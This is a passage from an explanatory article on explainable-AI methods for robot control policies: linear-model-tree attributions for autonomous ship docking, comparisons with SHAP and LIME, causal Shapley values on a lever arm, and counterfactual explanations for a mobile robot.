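Gjærum and colleagues write that users should evaluate both displays, including how quickly they convey information and how they affect trust, but the 2021 paper does not include this evaluation.

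### Should an explanation create trust?

The journal paper ends by calling the displays a step towards "understanding, or at least trusting, the model". In the thesis *Machine learning in robotics* (2023), however, Gjærum warns that people who don't understand a black box may trust it too little when it works well or too much when it doesn't.

Strümke, a coauthor of the journal paper, later rejected this use of the word. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Intelligence explained* (2024), Strümke calls it "meaningless to talk about trusting or having confidence in mechanical processes" and compares this to having confidence in a quadratic equation.

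The practical question, which doesn't need the word "trust", is whether operators let good manoeuvres continue and stop bad ones. Researchers could test this by showing operators recorded dockings with and without the display and counting the correct decisions. A display that made operators more comfortable with every manoeuvre, including the bad ones, would fail this test even if they liked it.

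Strümke also argues that every explanation is a simplification and that somebody has to decide what to leave out. The designers made that choice for the operator's display when they reduced the attributions to four scores.

### How the tree divides the credit

To explain an output, the program finds the leaf for the current state and multiplies each input by its coefficient in that leaf's formula. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products' absolute values:

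share of input f = w_f x_f / (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |w₈x₈|)

The shares can be positive or negative, and their absolute values add up to 1. The leaf's constant gets no share.

Take a leaf with two inputs and the formula y = 0.5a − 2b + 0.3:

| State | 0.5a | −2b | y | Share of a | Share of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 4, b = 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 1.3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| a = 0, b = 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.7 | 0 | −1 |

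In the second state, a gets no credit, although its coefficient is still 0.5, so a small change in a would affect the output as much as before. The share measures how much an input adds to the output compared with an input of zero, not how sensitive the output is to that input.

This matters at the berth, where the distances x̃ and ỹ are close to zero. In one episode from the conference paper, the tree assigned most of the importance to the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle once the ship had arrived. Gjærum and colleagues consider this correct, because those inputs were still changing while x̃ and ỹ were nearly constant, and a constant input cannot cause a change in the output. But the formula doesn't measure change, so unless the program shifts the inputs first, x̃ and ỹ would be assigned little importance at the berth even if the network reacted strongly to small changes in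 them.

The shares also depend on where the scale starts. If a developer measures a from 4 instead of 0, the input becomes a − 4 and the formula becomes y = 0.5(a − 4) − 2b + 2.3, which gives the same outputs. But at a = 4 the new input is zero, so its share falls from 2/3 to zero. SHAP instead compares each input with typical data. For a linear formula with independent inputs, it multiplies the coefficient by the input's distance from its average. If a averages 4, SHAP gives it a contribution of −2 at a = 0, where the tree gives it none. Neither answer is wrong, but a user needs to know which comparison the display uses.

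### Where leaf attributions break down

Gjærum and colleagues point out several problems with their method, including that the attribution uses only the leaf's formula and ignores the path through the tree. Suppose the policy slows the ship whenever an obstacle is within 30 metres, and the tree copies this with a split at 30 metres. If the formula in the leaf for distances under 30 metres gives no weight to obstacle distance, the explanation attributes none of the slowdown to the obstacle, even though the obstacle caused it. Adding the path to the explanation isn't a simple fix, because a tree can contain splits that have nothing to do with the prediction.

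A leaf with a constant output gives no explanation, since every product is zero. An almost constant leaf may be worse. With the formula y = 0.001a + 50, the input a gets 100% of the credit unless it is zero, although it hardly affects the output.

Attributions can also jump when the ship crosses from one leaf of the tree into another. In the conference paper's example, they were least clear between about steps 250 and 750, the last 500 steps before the ship settled at the berth. Some sudden changes may reflect a real change in the policy. But the network's output is continuous, so any jump in the tree's output at the border between two leaves comes from the tree. An operator could easily mistake it for a change in how the network is controlling the ship.

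A leaf's coefficients may also be wrong even when its outputs are accurate. The fidelity tests compare outputs, but the attributions depend on the coefficients, and when inputs are related, different coefficients can give nearly the same outputs. Comparing the coefficients with the network's slopes, meaning how much each output changes when one input changes slightly, would test the explanations more directly than output error does. A developer with access to the network could do this.

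### Two methods, two explanations of the same decision

Work on a robot arm shows how much an attribution can depend on the method. In *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, Remman and Lekkas (2021) trained a network to move a lever and used SHAP to explain its decisions on the real arm. SHAP gave the most credit to the lever's current and desired angles, which makes sense. But it gave surprisingly little to the arm's joint angles, given that the network controls those joints. Remman and Lekkas suspected that the cause was SHAP's assumption that inputs are independent.

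*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared the usual version of SHAP with a causal version that includes indirect effects. The joint angles, for example, determine where the gripper is, so they affect the network's decision both directly and through the gripper's distance from the lever. The causal version generally gave more credit to the joint angles and less to the distances than the usual version did. When the arm was pulling the lever, the usual version gave the two distances more than half of the credit for three of the four actions.

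Remman and colleagues conclude that causal explanations can agree better with human intuition. Such agreement is useful for communication but is weak evidence of accuracy, because a correct explanation of a network that behaves strangely should look strange. A leaf's formula also covers only direct effects, so it leaves out the effect the ship's position has by determining the distance to the nearest obstacle.

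### Is the tree faster than LIME and SHAP?

An attribution takes little more arithmetic than the tree's own prediction, so it costs far less than the network's decision that it explains.

SHAP requires much more computation. Remman and colleagues explain that an exact calculation has to consider every combination of present and absent inputs, or 2ᴺ for N inputs. Eight inputs give 256 combinations. A network can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from background data. With 100 background states, that makes 25,600 runs of the docking network, or about 4 billion multiplications. Practical versions of SHAP use approximations to reduce the computation.

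The conference paper gives no timings for SHAP or LIME. In the 2021 lever paper, Remman and Lekkas write that LIME is generally faster than SHAP, but they give no timings either. The abstract of *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking*, the paper that compares all three methods on the ship, also has none.

The tree is clearly faster, but SHAP may not be too slow for a network this small. A laptop can do billions of multiplications per second, so a well-written program might produce an explanation every second or so. The gap widens quickly with more inputs, and the first lever network had 20, which gives more than a million combinations.

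The tree also trades some accuracy for speed, because its attributions come from a copy of the network. LIME and SHAP query the network itself each time, though sometimes with unrealistic inputs. The network's own slopes are another fast option, since a computer can calculate them in the time it takes to run the network a few times, but unlike the tree, they require access to the network's internals.

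### What if the state were different?

Attributions explain why the network chose an action but not why it didn't choose another. Remman and colleagues consider their attributions most useful to developers and data scientists. They suggest that non-experts might benefit more from counterfactual explanations, which show how a different state would have led to a different action.

In the counterfactuals preprint, Gjærum and colleagues use the tree to search for that different state:

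1. The program finds the leaf for the current state and orders all the leaves by how close they are to it in the tree.
2. It takes the nearest leaves in turn and searches each for a state that differs little from the current one but leads to a very different action according to the leaf's formula.
3. It gives this state to the network and records the network's action.
4. It reports the change in state together with the change in action.

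The network supplies the action in step 3, so the explanation is always true of the network, even if the tree is inaccurate. But an inaccurate tree can still make the explanation useless, for example by leading to a state where the tree's action changes a lot and the network's hardly changes.

A distant leaf may also hold a better alternative, because similar states can end up far apart in the tree. Gjærum and colleagues describe an earlier method for trees that split on one input at a time. It searches every leaf and keeps the best result, which guarantees the best answer for the tree. The method handles only one output, but searching every leaf might also work for the docking tree, which has 312 leaves.

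### The formula behind the search

The search looks for the state x′ with the lowest score z:

z = |x − x′| − (y − y′)² − sparsity(x′)

Here x and y are the current state and action, and x′ and y′ are the alternatives. The first term penalises large changes to the state, and the second rewards large changes to the action. The last term is supposed to favour simple explanations that change only a few inputs.

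The preprint defines sparsity as the number of inputs that change, so the formula should add it. As printed, the formula subtracts it, which gives a lower, and therefore better, score to states with more changes. If two alternatives are otherwise equal, one that changes three inputs scores 2 points better than one that changes only one.

The version for specific questions, such as "why this action instead of Y?", has a similar problem. It should find an action close to Y, but the printed formula subtracts the squared distance from Y, which favors actions far from it. These may be printing errors that aren't in the program, but anyone reimplementing the method would need to correct both signs.

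Even with the right signs, the first formula may not find a small change. Suppose the action is twice a single input, which is now 0 and can go up to 3. Ignoring sparsity, changing the input by 1 scores 1 − 4 = −3, while changing it by 3 scores 3 − 36 = −33. The second score is lower, so the search raises the input to its limit. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that the balance between the terms is crucial and needs tuning.

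### Fast to compute, slow to read

Gjærum and colleagues timed the method on a laptop processor, using 250 states for each of two systems. An explanation took 0.036 seconds on average for docking and 0.21 seconds for a simulated pendulum. They consider this fast enough for live use because people take longer to interpret one.

Oddly, explanations for the pendulum took nearly six times as long on average as those for docking, even though the pendulum's tree is smaller (220 leaves against 312) and has only three inputs and one output. Gjærum and colleagues say that ordering the leaves takes the most time, which should make the larger tree slower. The averages also don't show how long the slowest explanations took, and an operator may need an explanation most when the robot is in an unusual state.

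Reading the explanations is the bigger bottleneck. The preprint presents the docking explanation as a table of changes to the ship's state and its five controls, because this was easier than describing them in words. Few people could absorb that table while the ship is docking. Gjærum and colleagues expect better graphics to help, and they leave for future work the question of how much people learn from these explanations.

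*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) lists the method as real-time in a review of how robots can explain themselves. It places the method on the top step of a ladder of causal reasoning, the step for questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The method answers such questions only in part, because it shows what the network would have done in another state but not whether the ship would then have docked or crashed.

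### States that cannot happen

The pendulum also shows how explanations can describe impossible states. Two of its inputs are the coordinates of its free end, which always lies on a circle. If the end is at (0.6, 0.8), the only other possible point at that height is (−0.6, 0.8). Almost any explanation that changes just one coordinate therefore describes a pendulum of a different length. Preferring simple explanations makes this worse, because the simplest ones change only one input.

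Gjærum and colleagues solved this by replacing the two coordinates with the pendulum's angle, which made every explanation physically possible. They expect the same fix to be much harder for the ship, whose position and heading determine several other inputs. The program could instead include the known relationships as constraints, but that can slow the search, and some relationships may be unknown.

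The conference paper criticises LIME and SHAP for the same weakness.

### Realistic alternatives for a laser scanner

In the 2025 paper on mobile robots, Remman and Lekkas prioritised realism and did not use a tree. Their robot, a TurtleBot3, steers with a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object in each of 180 directions. Neighbouring readings usually come from the same object, so changing them separately produces noise that no real room could cause.

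Remman and Lekkas change the robot's virtual surroundings rather than editing its scanner readings directly. Their program places virtual circles and rectangles around the robot and calculates what the scanner would measure. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best candidates, searches for an arrangement that leads to the action the user asked about. The user specifies that action as a range, such as any backward speed with little turning, so there is no need to define how different an action must be.

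Lekkas and coauthors asked what would make a robot in a simulated corridor reverse. Their method produced a plausible scene, while DiCE, an existing method that changes the readings directly, produced noise. They admit that the comparison may favour their method, which they designed for this kind of data.

Realism makes the searches slow. The two that Lekkas and coauthors timed took 205.51 and 39.84 seconds, far too long for an operator who has to decide whether to intervene. A developer could wait that long and learn something useful. For example, the robot tended to turn left around an obstacle, so the researchers asked what would make it turn right. All 100 explanations put obstacles only on the left, which suggests that the robot turns left by default.

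They also tested explanations on the real robot. When it was in an empty room with the goal straight ahead, the program predicted that an obstacle in front would make the robot reverse. The robot did reverse when they put a cardboard box there.

Next they tried to make the robot crash. The robot reversed when a large box was in front of it, so they asked the program what would make it drive forward. Its answer was to add more obstacles, so they placed a small box beside the large one. The robot started forward, but then manoeuvred back and forth, turned right and drove around both boxes. The explanation had correctly predicted the robot's first action but not what it would do next.
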